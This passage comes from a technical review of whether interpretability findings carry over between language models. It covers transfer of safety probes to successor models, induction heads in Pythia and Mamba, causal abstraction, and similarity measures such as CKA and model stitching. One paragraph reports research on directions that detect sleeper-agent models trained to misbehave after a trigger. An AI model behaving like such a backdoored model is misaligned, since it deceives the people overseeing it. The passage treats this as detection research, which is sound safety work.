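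The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17 to 35 degrees in the successors. Yet the probes' AUC, the probability that an unsafe prompt scores higher than a safe one, changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. One reason is that the rotations are modest. If rotation were the only change, the fraction of the separation between the two groups that a probe kept would equal the cosine of the angle, which is 0.82 to 0.86 in the reasoning models. The probes kept 0.88 to 0.98. Directions for 38 properties unrelated to safety rotated by similar amounts in the reasoning models, so the safety direction was not unusual.

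A probe may transfer because it detects something simpler than harmfulness. On a second set of prompts, these probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful, and on some models they were only slightly better than a classifier that used only the text. Tsatsos also gave every model raw prompts, without the template that normally surrounds a user's message to a chat model, so the probes may perform differently in deployment.

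None of these successes is evidence that independently trained models share mechanisms. McCann's SAEs failed on other seeds until rotated. SAEs and probes often work on fine-tuned models without rotation, probably because those models inherit the base model's coordinates. Tsatsos describes a similar contrast in work by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who looked for directions that detect "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave after a trigger. The directions worked across sleeper agents with the same base model but not across different base models.

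A fine-tuned model doesn't necessarily keep every mechanism of its base model. Tsatsos cites Prakash and colleagues, who found that the same components track which object has which property in a base model and its fine-tuned version, but more strongly in the fine-tuned version. He also cites Nguyen and colleagues, who found that some training methods produce a distinct mechanism for refusing requests. A component that a base model already uses may therefore be more likely to survive fine-tuning than one that fine-tuning is meant to change.

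### Larger models of the same family

Larger models have more layers and heads, so their parts have no predefined counterparts in smaller models. Tigges and colleagues still found name movers, S-inhibition heads and copy-suppression heads in the IOI circuits of all the Pythia models they analysed from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The smallest model lacked the duplicate-token heads that the others used.

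Circuits tended to contain more components in larger models, with correlations between 0.6 and 0.9 depending on the task. Pythia has only six sizes in this range, so the lower correlations could easily arise by chance. A larger model also has more components for an extraction method to choose from. The trend therefore doesn't show that larger models use more complicated algorithms.

Heads of the same kind also emerged after similar amounts of training. Name movers appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens regardless of model size, around when performance on IOI improved. Beyond a certain size, larger models did not learn sooner, and on IOI the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models learned more slowly than the mid-sized ones.

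The timing may agree partly because EleutherAI trained all sizes of Pythia on the same data in the same order (*Pythia*, 2023). After 4 billion tokens, any two Pythia models have been trained on the same text, including any examples that teach them to copy names. We would need models trained on data in different orders to separate the effect of the shared order from a general tendency of language models.

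Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) compared features across model sizes in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*. They fitted an affine map (a matrix plus a constant vector) from one model's residual stream to another's and used it to transfer SAE weights. They concluded that small and large models have highly similar representation spaces. Starting from a transferred SAE could halve the compute needed to train one for the larger model. The transferred SAE still needed training, so the map was only a useful approximation. An affine map can stretch and skew the space, so success with one is weaker evidence of shared geometry than success with a rotation.

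### Other families and architectures

Mechanisms differ more often between model families than within them. A 2026 study of how models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters compare two numbers found consistent attention heads within the Qwen family, but earlier and more distributed processing in other models. Agreement among Qwen models is weaker evidence of universality than agreement between families, because models from one developer usually have similar designs and training data.

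*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compared Pythia with Qwen2.5 on IOI and two other kinds of circuit. Qwen2.5's circuits were far more concentrated and stable than Pythia's at similar sizes. Venkatesh attributes this to Qwen2.5's grouped-query attention, which is plausible, but the two families also differ in their training data and recipes.

A component that recurs can still have a different effect on the same task. When a model is about to predict a word that already appears in the text, copy-suppression heads lower that word's score. In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, these heads are the negative name movers, which make the right name less likely. Tigges and colleagues found that in Pythia they help, because they mostly suppress the repeated name, which is the wrong answer. Whether the heads count as the same in both models therefore depends on whether we define them by what they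 do to repeated words or by their contribution to IOI.

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compares two models that differ more, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M. Each Mamba layer uses a running state instead of attention heads, updating it at every token and reading from it to produce an output. Before each update, a short convolution mixes the current token with the three before it.

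Researchers trained SAEs on every layer of a Pythia model and a Mamba model, then ran both models on a million tokens. For each Pythia feature, they found the Mamba feature whose activation correlated most closely with its own. These correlations averaged 0.681. The average was 0.725 when they searched a Pythia model trained from another seed, and 0.806 when they searched new SAEs trained on the original Pythia model. A random SAE would almost never average more than 0.196.

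Extraction noise alone keeps the correlation well below 1, so the ceiling for comparison is 0.806. Relative to that ceiling, a new seed lowers the correlation by 0.081, and the change to Mamba lowers it by a further 0.044. The second figure is probably an underestimate, because Mamba has 24 layers to Pythia's 12. Each Pythia feature therefore had twice as many candidates, which tends to raise the best correlation. Wang, Ge and colleagues also searched from Mamba to Pythia and report that this did not affect their conclusion.

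These correlations are much higher than the 0.25 to 0.44 that McCann found between Pythia seeds after rotation. McCann checked whether one particular feature kept its meaning in another model, while Wang, Ge and colleagues searched hundreds of thousands of features for the best match. Their method can find a shared feature wherever it is, but chance inflates its correlations more, and several features can match the same one.

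Much of the similarity comes from simple features. Pairs with a correlation near 1 typically respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a digit. Pythia and Mamba share a tokenizer and training data, so we would expect both to represent individual tokens. Features that GPT-4o rated as more complex matched less well, both between Pythia and Mamba and between Pythia seeds. Two features can have a lower correlation because they favour different examples of the same theme, so the researchers could not confidently identify any feature as specific to one architecture.

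The same difficulty affects crosscoders, which learn one dictionary of features for two models at once. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) uses them to track which concepts change or appear when a base model becomes a chat model. Wang, Ge and colleagues warn that a crosscoder could list one concept as two model-specific features if the two models respond most strongly to different examples.

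### Induction heads

The strongest example of a recurring mechanism is the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated sequences. If a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada", the head attends to the word that followed the first "Ada" and raises the score of "Lovelace".

In a transformer, this usually takes two heads in different layers. A previous-token head first copies information about "Ada" to the position of "Lovelace". At the second "Ada", the induction head attends to the position that holds this information and copies "Lovelace" to the output. The first head is necessary because the position of "Lovelace" initially contains nothing about the word before it.

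Tigges and colleagues found that induction heads emerged in most of their Pythia models soon after 2 billion tokens. They note that Olsson and colleagues had found them emerging after 2 to 5 billion tokens in models of all sizes, so Pythia's shared data order cannot fully explain the similar timing. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes the evidence on universal circuits as mixed, but lists induction heads among the components found in several language models.

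Mamba has no attention heads, but it has a counterpart to induction heads. Wang, Ge and colleagues used path patching to trace how it continues a sequence A B … A with B. They replaced one part of the computation at a time with its value from a prompt with a different A or B, and measured how much the score for B fell. The state in layer 17 had by far the largest effect. The crucial information entered that state one position after B, where the convolution's window still covers both A and B. When A appears again, the model uses A to retrieve B from the state.

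The transformer and Mamba both store a token B together with the token before it and retrieve B when that earlier token returns, so Wang, Ge and colleagues conclude that the two models implement the same algorithm. The circuits differ, since the transformer uses attention heads in two layers while Mamba's main steps happen within one. Mamba also stores B one position late, although its design would allow it to store B immediately, and this delay is unexplained. The researchers acknowledge that they compared the circuits only qualitatively.

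Induction may recur across models because it is useful so often. Names, phrases and code all repeat, so copying what came next last time improves the prediction of the next token. Tigges and colleagues connect their results to the "quantization model" of neural scaling, according to which models learn the most frequently used skills first. If so, models trained on similar text should learn the most common skills early and at similar times, whatever their size.

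The task also allows fairly few alternative solutions. A model has to connect each token with its predecessor and then look up the match, and it can do both with operations that the architecture already provides. In modular addition, by contrast, many sets of frequencies work about equally well, and networks trained from different seeds often use different sets. This explanation is an inference from a few cases, and nobody has tested it by varying how often a skill is useful or how many solutions it has. But it is a reason for caution about rarer and more complex abilities. Tigges and colleagues similarly note that their own tasks were simple enough for small models and may have allowed fewer algorithms than harder tasks would.

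Researchers can recognise induction heads in models of very different sizes partly because they define these heads by what they attend to and which token they promote. The definition doesn't specify a layer, a direction or exactly how the head finds its match, so two heads that meet it may still differ in any of these ways.

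## Matching mechanisms by the role they play

The role criterion counts two mechanisms as the same if they do the same causal job in their models, wherever they are and however many components they use. They differ if an intervention that should affect both models in the same way has different effects. A transformer's induction head and its counterpart in Mamba have no parts in common, so they can count as the same mechanism only under a criterion that, like this one, ignores parts.

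### Outputs, components and algorithms

The most permissive version of the criterion compares only outputs, so a network that sorts a list can match one that counts. This tests behaviour and needs no interpretability research.

A stricter version compares components by function, meaning what information a component takes in and what effect it has. Researchers can then look for a name mover head in any transformer, whatever the head's index.

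Functional definitions leave some choices open. Head 5.9 of Pythia-160m gradually stopped acting as a successor head, so researchers have to decide how weak the behaviour can get before the label no longer applies. They also have to specify which inputs matter, since copy-suppression heads help with IOI in Pythia but reduce performance on it in GPT-2 small. And when several heads perform a function together, it may be that none of them meets the definition alone.

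In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) use three conditions for saying that part of a system represents a property. The part must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to do the task, and it must be possible for the part to misrepresent the property. For example, if an activation represents whether two shapes are the same, setting it to "same" when they differ should cause the model to make the corresponding mistake. An activation that only correlates with sameness would fail this test.

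The strictest way to match mechanisms by role is to check whether two models run the same high-level algorithm. This means comparing their intermediate results and how each depends on the others, as well as the jobs of single components. Two models could contain the same kinds of head but connect them differently, or run the same algorithm without any heads that match one to one.

### Multiple realisation

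The case for comparing roles draws on an argument from the philosophy of mind. In the 1960s, Hilary Putnam argued that pain cannot be a single physical state of the brain, because people and octopuses could both be in pain despite having very different nervous systems. Philosophers call this multiple realisation. In the 1970s, Jerry Fodor extended the argument to other sciences. A law of economics can cover every exchange of money, even though coins and cheques have little in common physically.

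Geiger and colleagues cite both among the many who argued that even with unlimited access to a brain, we would still be far from explaining thought. Researchers already have nearly that much access to neural networks. They can read and change every activation, but a full list of activations does not explain how a network adds two numbers.

In neuroscience, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, simulated millions of versions of a small circuit that drives rhythmic stomach movements in crabs and lobsters. They varied the properties of the neurons and the strengths of the connections, and found that very different settings could produce nearly the same rhythm. A rule that required connection strengths to match would have missed this similarity.

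These arguments show that one role can have many physical forms, but not that two particular models share a role above the level of their outputs. The simulated circuits produced matching activity but could still respond differently if the same connection failed in each. Researchers therefore have a reason to look for shared algorithms, but they still need a test for them.

### How causal abstraction works

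The usual test comes from the theory of causal abstraction, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes as a common language for mechanistic interpretability. It begins with a high-level causal model, which is a set of variables and a rule for computing each one from the others. Geiger and colleagues use a task with two pairs of objects. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. One algorithm for this is:

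- $B_1$ records whether the first pair matches.
- $B_2$ records whether the second pair matches.
- The answer is "yes" if $B_1 = B_2$.

The next step is to map the network's activations to these variables. The map assigns each variable its own non-overlapping group of units and defines which activations of that group stand for which value. The comparison excludes units without a variable.

The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if interventions have corresponding effects in both. Let $L$ be the network, $H$ the algorithm, $i$ an intervention on the network and $\omega(i)$ the corresponding intervention on the algorithm. If $\tau$ translates activations into values of the high-level variables, the condition is

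$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

In words, changing the network, running it and translating the result should give the same values as translating the change and running the algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this equation alone does not specify where in the network each variable sits. The separate groups of units specify that.

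In practice, researchers use interchange interventions. They run the network on a base input, but replace the activations of the units for $B_1$ with their activations from a donor input. They make the same change in the algorithm by computing $B_1$ from the donor input and everything else from the base input. The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of these tests in which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

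Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own neurons. Researchers therefore apply an invertible map $\phi$ to a layer's activations, swap some of the resulting coordinates, and apply $\phi^{-1}$ to return to ordinary activations. Distributed alignment search, developed by Geiger and colleagues, trains $\phi$ to make the swaps have the predicted effects. They report that a rotation of one layer was enough to find the algorithm above in a network trained on the pairs task, while groups of neurons were not.

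### One algorithm in different units

We can build two networks that run this algorithm with different units. Let each object be 0 or 1. For a pair $(a, b)$, network A has one unit that computes $\max(0, a-b)$ and another that computes $\max(0, b-a)$. Network B has one unit that computes $a+b$ and another that computes $\max(0, a+b-1)$. Network A adds its two units, and network B subtracts twice its second unit from its first. In both networks, the result is 1 if $a$ and $b$ differ and 0 if they match.

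| Pair | Units in A | Units in B | Signal in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 0 |

Both networks do the same for the second pair and answer "yes" if the two signals are equal. For the base input (1,1,0,1), the first pair matches and the second does not, so both answer "no". We then replace the values of the first-pair units with those from the donor input (0,1,0,0), whose first pair differs. In A they change from 0, 0 to 0, 1, and in B from 2, 1 to 1, 0. In each network, both signals are now 1, so the answer changes to "yes", as the algorithm predicts. The algorithm predicts the output correctly for every base and donor, so both networks have an IIA of 100%.

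Neither network's activations can be computed from the other's, because only B's units distinguish (0,0) from (1,1) and only A's distinguish (0,1) from (1,0). A method that compared activations directly would find a real difference here, but that difference doesn't count under the role criterion.

A third network could give the same answers by counting the ones among all four objects and answering "yes" if the count is even. Suppose it has a layer that holds only this count. The donors (1,0,0,0) and (0,0,1,0) both have a count of 1, so they produce identical activations in that layer. But the first pair differs in the first donor and matches in the second, so the algorithm predicts different answers after the two swaps. The network must give the same answer after either swap, so no map can be used to locate $B_1$ in that layer. The test therefore distinguishes this network from A and B, although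 all three give identical outputs.

### When the map does the work

That network fails because its layer discards information about the input. If a layer keeps all of that information, a sufficiently complicated map can make almost any algorithm fit. Geiger and colleagues discuss a case that shows how.

Suppose a layer has two units. $D_1$ records whether the first pair matches, and $D_2$ holds the final answer. The output copies $D_2$, so $D_1$ has no effect. We can still define $B_1$ as $D_1$, and $B_2$ as 1 when $D_1 = D_2$ and 0 otherwise. For the base input (1,1,0,1), $D_1$ is 1 and $D_2$ is 0, so $B_1$ is 1 and $B_2$ is 0. If we change $B_1$ to 0 and keep $B_2$ at 0, $D_1$ becomes 0 and must still differ from $D_2$, so the inverse map sets $D_2$ to 1. The answer changes from "no" to "yes", as the algorithm predicts when $B_1$ and $B_2$ match.

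This map has an IIA of 100%, although the network never combines $B_1$ and $B_2$. The map does that itself when it rewrites $D_2$.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a general version of this result. If the map can be any invertible function on each layer, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it, under these assumptions:

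- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- Every layer has some activations that lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The result depends on the second and third assumptions. If the activations identify the input, a map can in effect recover the input, compute what the algorithm would do, and output activations that produce that answer. Sutter and colleagues also proved that transformers with random weights almost always satisfy the second assumption if we ignore rounding, so the counting network's failure does not provide a general way to avoid the result.

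If every network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it, then any two such networks share all their algorithms. Saying that two models use the same algorithm would then mean only that they produce the same outputs.

This is also a problem in practice. Sutter and colleagues compared rotations with reversible neural networks, a flexible kind of invertible map. On the task with two pairs, rotations worked well in the early layers of a small trained network but much worse in the third. The flexible maps worked almost perfectly in all three layers and reached over 80% even on networks with random weights.

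They then tested IOI on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the two names appeared in the order ABAB or ABBA. The flexible maps reached nearly perfect IIA on untrained models of every size. An untrained model can't do the task, so the map itself must have learned to do it. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task.

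### Restricting the map and testing it on new inputs

One reply is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. This excludes the map that relied on the idle unit $D_1$. If $D_2$ is the same in the base and the donor, a linear map changes $D_2$ by the same amount whenever $D_1$ changes in a given way. But the algorithm needs the answer to change from "yes" to "no" for some base inputs and from "no" to "yes" for others. Linear maps are also justified on practical grounds, because a later layer can easily read out linearly encoded information.

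In Pythia-410M, the accuracy of linear maps broadly followed the model's own performance during training and became nearly perfect only at the end. Sutter and colleagues take this as intuitive support for linear maps, but say they can't justify it formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task. So a linear map's score on a trained model should be compared with its score on an untrained one.

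*Parasite Features* (2026) gives another reason not to rely on linearity alone. Some linear maps picked out "parasite" features, which link causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the variable researchers are looking for. In one task, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Pure rotations failed to recover meaningful representations in tasks that needed a more expressive map.

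A linear rule can also miss real variables. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks that store a sequence non-linearly, by adding vectors whose directions encode the symbols and whose sizes encode their positions. They knew of no pretrained language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly, but failing to find an algorithm with a linear map is only moderate evidence that a model lacks it.

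Geiger and colleagues prefer to accept that a network implements an algorithm even when the map is very complicated, but deny that this always explains the network's behaviour. A good explanation should let us predict what the network will do with new inputs. If a child solves the pairs task with shapes and faces by comparing each pair, we can predict that the child will also solve it with arrows. An arbitrary map fitted to shapes and faces gives us no reason to expect this.

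One of Sutter and colleagues' own experiments supports the reply. The IIA was low when the IOI test sentences contained different names from the ones used to train the map. Their near-perfect scores came from new sentences that reused the training names. Geiger and colleagues also cite work by Huang and others in which variables found with linear maps helped predict a model's behaviour on variants of a task, such as the same question about prices in a different currency.

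Testing on new inputs would not expose every bad map, though. The map with the idle unit is exact for all sixteen possible inputs, so it would pass any such test. Ablation would expose it, because removing $D_1$ doesn't change the output. To claim that two models share an algorithm, researchers would therefore need to show that the same restricted kind of map works in both on new inputs, and that the units it relies on affect the output. Even then, the models might share only that description, since Méloux and colleagues found networks that matched more than one algorithm perfectly.

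### Comparing algorithms without naming them

Causal abstraction also requires someone to propose the algorithm first. Sun and Toneva try to avoid this. They ask whether two models share an interpretation, meaning a high-level causal model that abstracts a circuit in the network. Under their criterion, equivalent interpretations have the same implementations, so they compare sets of implementations instead of written descriptions.

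They fix a class of allowed maps and collect every version of the network that an interpretation describes under one of those maps. These versions are the interpretation's implementations. The distance between two interpretations is the Hausdorff distance between their sets of implementations, which is the largest distance from any implementation in either set to the nearest one in the other. It is small when every implementation in each set has a close neighbour in the other. They call the largest distance between two implementations of the same interpretation that interpretation's compression. A vague interpretation has high compression because it covers very different networks.

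They also show why the level of detail has to be fixed in advance. Any model can be described as a single step from input to output, so if matching at some level of detail were enough, all models with the same outputs would count as equivalent. The maps must also be restricted. Otherwise, if two circuits give the same outputs and each has a component that does nothing, one can translate between them by mapping all of one circuit's variables into the other's idle component.

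Sun and Toneva cannot list every implementation of a real model's algorithm, so they estimate equivalence with a procedure called Congruity. It compares hidden representations by the error that remains after the best linear map from each model to the other. Given two models and a number of rounds $n$, it works as follows:

1. Set a counter $s$ to zero.
2. Draw two variants of model 1 that should have the same interpretation, and two variants of model 2.
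3. Take one variant of model 1. If it is at least as close to the other variant of model 1 as to a variant of model 2, add 1 to $s$.
4. Do the same starting from a variant of model 2.
5. After $n$ rounds, return $1 - |s/n - 1|$.

If both models' variants come from the same population, a variant of model 1 is as likely to be closer to model 2 as to its own sibling. Each comparison then adds 1 about half the time, so $s/n$ and the score are both about 1. If siblings are always closer, $s/n$ is 2 and the score is 0. For example, 60 successes in one direction and 50 in the other over 100 rounds give $s = 110$ and a score of 0.9.

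Adding the two directions together can hide a clear difference. Suppose the variants of model 2 lie at the corners of a square, and those of model 1 all lie at its centre. A variant at the centre is always closer to its sibling than to a corner, while a variant at a corner is always closer to the centre than to another corner. So $s/n$ is 1 and the score is a perfect 1, although the two sets don't overlap. Reporting the two directions separately would reveal the difference.

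Sun and Toneva support the procedure with upper and lower bounds on the distance between interpretations. The lower bound should show that very different representations imply different interpretations:

$$d_{\text{interp}} \geq \frac{d_{\text{repr}} - (\delta_1 + \delta_2 + \Delta)}{\mathrm{Lip}(\rho_1) + 1}$$

Here $d_{\text{repr}}$ is the distance between the two models' representations, and $\Delta$ bounds how much their outputs differ. Each $\delta$ bounds the error when a linear map predicts a model's output from its representations, or its representations from its output. The denominator measures how strongly a change in the circuit can affect the representations.

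However, $d_{\text{repr}}$ is at most $\delta_1 + \delta_2 + \Delta$, by a lemma in the same paper. The numerator is therefore never positive, and the bound never rules out equivalence. This follows from the definition of representations. If each model's representations are nearly a linear function of its output, and the outputs nearly agree, the representations must nearly agree too. The upper bound includes the compression of both interpretations, so it is not very informative when they are vague. The evidence for Congruity is therefore mainly experimental.

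### Permutation detectors and IOI

The first experiment used programs with known differences, namely the six that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 once. After sorting the list, the four sorting programs apply different checks:

- whether all neighbouring numbers differ by the same amount;
- whether a descending list becomes constant when each number's position is added to it;
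- whether the list and its reverse have constant sums when paired up;
- whether odd and even numbers alternate.

Both counting programs look for duplicates. One searches the original list, then checks the sums of neighbouring numbers. The other first replaces each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list.

They compiled each program into a transformer and then trained 100 variants of it from new random weights. The variants had between two and six layers, two and eight heads per layer, and embeddings of 32 to 2,048 dimensions. They trained the variants with interchange interventions so that each would follow the compiled program's intermediate steps as well as its output.

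Variants of the same program had high Congruity scores. Pairs of different sorting programs averaged 0.43, while pairs of one sorting and one counting program averaged 0.01. The procedure separated the two strategies almost completely, despite large differences in architecture within each. It also gave intermediate scores to programs that share a sorting step, which Sun and Toneva suggest could make it a graded measure.

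This is fairly strong evidence that Congruity can detect known differences, but the test is easier than comparing ordinary models. Training forced each variant to represent the steps of a particular program, while ordinary training rewards only the output. An ordinary network might represent the same steps less clearly, or mix several strategies.

For IOI, Sun and Toneva compared GPT-2 and Pythia models with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. They made ten variants of each model by replacing the outputs of attention heads outside its IOI circuit with those the heads would have produced if the two names had swapped places. They then compared representations on 200 sentences.

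Scores averaged 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. If siblings are usually closer, a score of 0.13 means they were closer in about 93% of comparisons, and a score of 0.92 means they were closer in 54%. The grouping agrees with earlier circuit studies, which found one circuit in GPT-2 small and medium and a different one across the Pythia models.

But the same grouping would appear if Congruity were detecting model families. GPT-2 and Pythia differ in training data and design as well as in their circuits, and all of these can affect representations. To separate the two explanations, we would need two models from one family with different IOI algorithms, or two from different families with the same algorithm. Sun and Toneva also can't explain why Pythia-160M scored higher than expected with GPT-2 medium, or why Pythia-410M did with GPT-2 small.

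Scores from different experiments are also hard to compare, because a score in the middle of the range has no fixed meaning. Sun and Toneva got a score of 0.48 when they compared GPT-2's ordinary next-word prediction with its ability to name parts of speech. This is higher than the average score between two sorting programs, although next-word prediction involves far more than grammar.

### Do patched variants stand in for other seeds?

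The IOI variants share all their weights with the original model and differ only in the outputs of heads that the researchers judged unimportant. In their slides, Sun and Toneva give the intuition that if two models have the same interpretation, suitable perturbations of one can make it "look like" the other. Patching a few heads is unlikely to make a model look like one trained from a different seed, because the two may use different heads, directions or intermediate quantities.

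The Congruity score depends heavily on how we make the variants, as the networks that add numbers on a clock show. With a modulus of 7, seed A used frequencies 1 and 2, and seed B used 1 and 3. If we make variants by patching unimportant parts of each network, A's variants still use 1 and 2, and B's still use 1 and 3. A's variants are closer to A than B is, and B's variants are closer to B than A is, so the score is close to 0. If we instead make variants by retraining from new seeds, the frequencies vary as much among A's variants as among B's. Neither set is closer to its own model, so the score is close to 1.

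The same two networks can therefore pass or fail depending on how we make the variants. Patching tests whether they share the same frequencies, while retraining tests whether the same training process could have produced both. Sun and Toneva acknowledge that the level of the comparison depends entirely on the interventions that generate the variants.

In their theory, suitable interventions can reach every implementation, because an intervention may replace all of a network's functions with another network's. The patches in the IOI experiment are much more limited. The theory also shows what happens if the sampling misses some implementations. To estimate the compression of an interpretation to within a chosen error, with probability above $1 - \delta$, it is enough to sample

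$$m \geq \frac{\ln C - \ln \delta}{p_{\min}}$$

interventions. $C$ is the number of small regions needed to cover all the implementations, and $p_{\min}$ is the lowest probability that a random intervention lands in any one of them. With 20 regions, $p_{\min} = 0.02$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this comes to 300 variants, compared with the ten per model in the IOI experiment. If patching never reaches the region where another seed's solution lies, $p_{\min}$ is zero and no number of variants is enough.

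The permutation detectors are closer to independent seeds, since each started from new random weights. But Sun and Toneva chose the program each had to follow, so we can't tell from these variants which algorithms ordinary training would find. A direct check would be to run Congruity with patched variants on several seeds of one Pythia model. If the seeds scored as low with one another as GPT-2 does with Pythia, the score of 0.13 would not be evidence that GPT-2 and Pythia use different algorithms.

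## Matching representations by subspace

Like Sun and Toneva's procedure, the subspace criterion relies on maps between two models' activations. Two models share a variable if a permitted map between their activation spaces matches the directions that encode it in one model to those that encode it in the other. They differ if one model stores a variable that no permitted map matches to directions in the other. We can apply this criterion without first proposing an algorithm, but the result depends on which maps we permit.

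### How the choice of map changes the verdict

Suppose we give a model four yes-or-no questions, two in English and two in French. In each language, the correct answer to one question is "yes" and to the other is "no". Let $u$ be 1 for English and −1 for French, and let $v$ be 1 if the correct answer is "yes" and −1 if it is "no". Model A has a layer with two activations, $5u$ and $v$. Its later layers use only $v$ to answer, although language has a much larger effect on the activations.

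We can compare A with four other models. The last two columns give two common similarity scores.

| Model | Activations | Simplest map to A | CCA | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped | $v$ and $5u$ | Permutation | 1 | 1 |
| Rotated | $(5u-v)/\sqrt2$ and $(5u+v)/\sqrt2$ | Rotation | 1 | 1 |
| Rescaled | $u$ and $5v$ | Linear | 1 | 0.08 |
| Scrambled | $5u$ and $uv$ | Nonlinear | 0.5 | 0.998 |

If we allow only permutations, only the swapped model matches A. If we also allow rotations, the rotated model matches too, and if we allow any invertible linear map, so does the rescaled one. No linear map can recover $v$ from the scrambled model, because $v$ is uncorrelated with both $u$ and $uv$ over the four questions. A nonlinear map can, because $u \times uv = v$, so all the models match if we allow nonlinear maps.

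A transformer's symmetries suggest allowing permutations of MLP neurons, rotations of the residual stream and any invertible linear map on the values inside an attention head. But separately trained models are not exact copies, so researchers often fit a more flexible map to find approximate matches. If arbitrary nonlinear maps were allowed, almost any two representations would count as matching, for the same reason that almost any model satisfies causal abstraction under such maps.

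### Canonical correlation and centred kernel alignment

Instead of fitting a map, researchers often calculate a score that ignores certain maps. Let $X$ and $Y$ be two models' activations on the same $n$ inputs, with one row per input and the average subtracted. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the pair of directions, one in each model, whose activations correlate most strongly. It then finds the next-best pair that is uncorrelated with those already found, and so on. One summary is the mean of the squared correlations $\rho_i$:

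$$R^2_{\text{CCA}} = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p} \rho_i^2 = \frac{\|Q_Y^\top Q_X\|_F^2}{p}$$

Here $p$ is the width of the narrower layer, and the columns of $Q_X$ and $Q_Y$ are orthonormal bases for the column spaces of $X$ and $Y$. Applying an invertible linear map to either layer's activations does not change the score.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), the measure that Bali and colleagues used for residual streams, compares the dot products between all pairs of inputs in one model with those in the other. In its linear form, this reduces to

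$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

Rotating a representation or rescaling it uniformly leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching a single direction changes it. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) shows that CKA resembles CCA with each direction weighted by its variance.

That weighting can hide the loss of an important direction. For A and the scrambled model, $X^\top X$ and $Y^\top Y$ both have 100 and 4 on the diagonal, while $Y^\top X$ has 100 and 0. CKA is therefore $100^2/(100^2 + 4^2)$, or 0.998, although the scrambled model has lost the only direction that determines A's answer. CCA counts both directions equally and gives 0.5. For the rescaled model, CKA is too low, at only 0.08, although a linear map recovers everything in A.

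CCA is uninformative when a layer has at least as many independent directions as there are inputs, because a linear map can then turn its activations into any others. Kornblith and colleagues prove that any score unchanged by invertible linear maps has this problem, since it is the same for all such layers. They also argue that scale is meaningful, since gradient descent learns high-variance directions first and networks trained from different seeds have similar high-variance directions.

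"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" tested similarity scores on ten image networks of the same design trained from different seeds. For each layer, it checked whether the most similar layer in another network was the one at the same depth. Linear CKA picked the layer at the same depth 99.3% of the time, compared with 10.6% for $R^2_{\text{CCA}}$. In transformers, all the scores did reasonably well. CKA can therefore recognise corresponding layers, but this is a much easier task than detecting whether they share a particular variable.

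CKA also needs a baseline. For two unrelated sets of Gaussian activations, each with $d$ dimensions and measured on $n$ inputs, CKA is about $d/(n+d)$. With 4,096 dimensions and 1,024 inputs, that is 0.8. Real activations vary mostly in fewer directions, so their baseline is usually lower, but wider models can still look more alike just because they are wider.

### Transplanting activations between models

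Model stitching compares models with an experiment instead of a score. Researchers take one model's activations at some layer, apply a map, and feed the result into the remaining layers of a second model. They train only the map. If the combined model performs well, the first model's activations contain the information that the second model's later layers need.

A transplant tests the directions that affect the output, even if activations vary little along them. With a linear map, a transplant from the rescaled model into A would work perfectly, despite the CKA of 0.08. No linear map would let a transplant from the scrambled model get all four answers right. If we replaced $v$ with $uv$, A would answer correctly in English and wrongly in French.

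A successful stitch can overstate how similar two models are. The map may use information that the first model contains but never uses, and it only has to produce one workable activation for each output. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) cites work that successfully stitched together networks trained on notably different tasks.

Grant's own method, Model Alignment Search (MAS), adapts distributed alignment search to several models. Each model $i$ gets its own rotation $Q_i$ (with a scale factor), which is meant to gather the information that affects behaviour into the first few coordinates. An intervention replaces only those coordinates in model $i$ with the ones from model $j$:

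$$h_i^{\text{new}} = Q_i^{-1}\big((I - D)\,Q_i h_i + D\,Q_j h_j\big)$$

The matrix $D$ keeps the chosen coordinates and sets the rest to zero. Grant trains the rotations on swaps between models in both directions and on swaps within each model, which makes the rotations less likely to rely on irrelevant information. The score is the interchange intervention accuracy in the worse direction.

Grant tested MAS on small networks that read a sequence of objects and then output the same number of response tokens. For two recurrent networks trained from different seeds, stitching worked almost perfectly with a rank-two map, while MAS needed about four dimensions. Grant takes this as evidence that MAS is the more demanding test.

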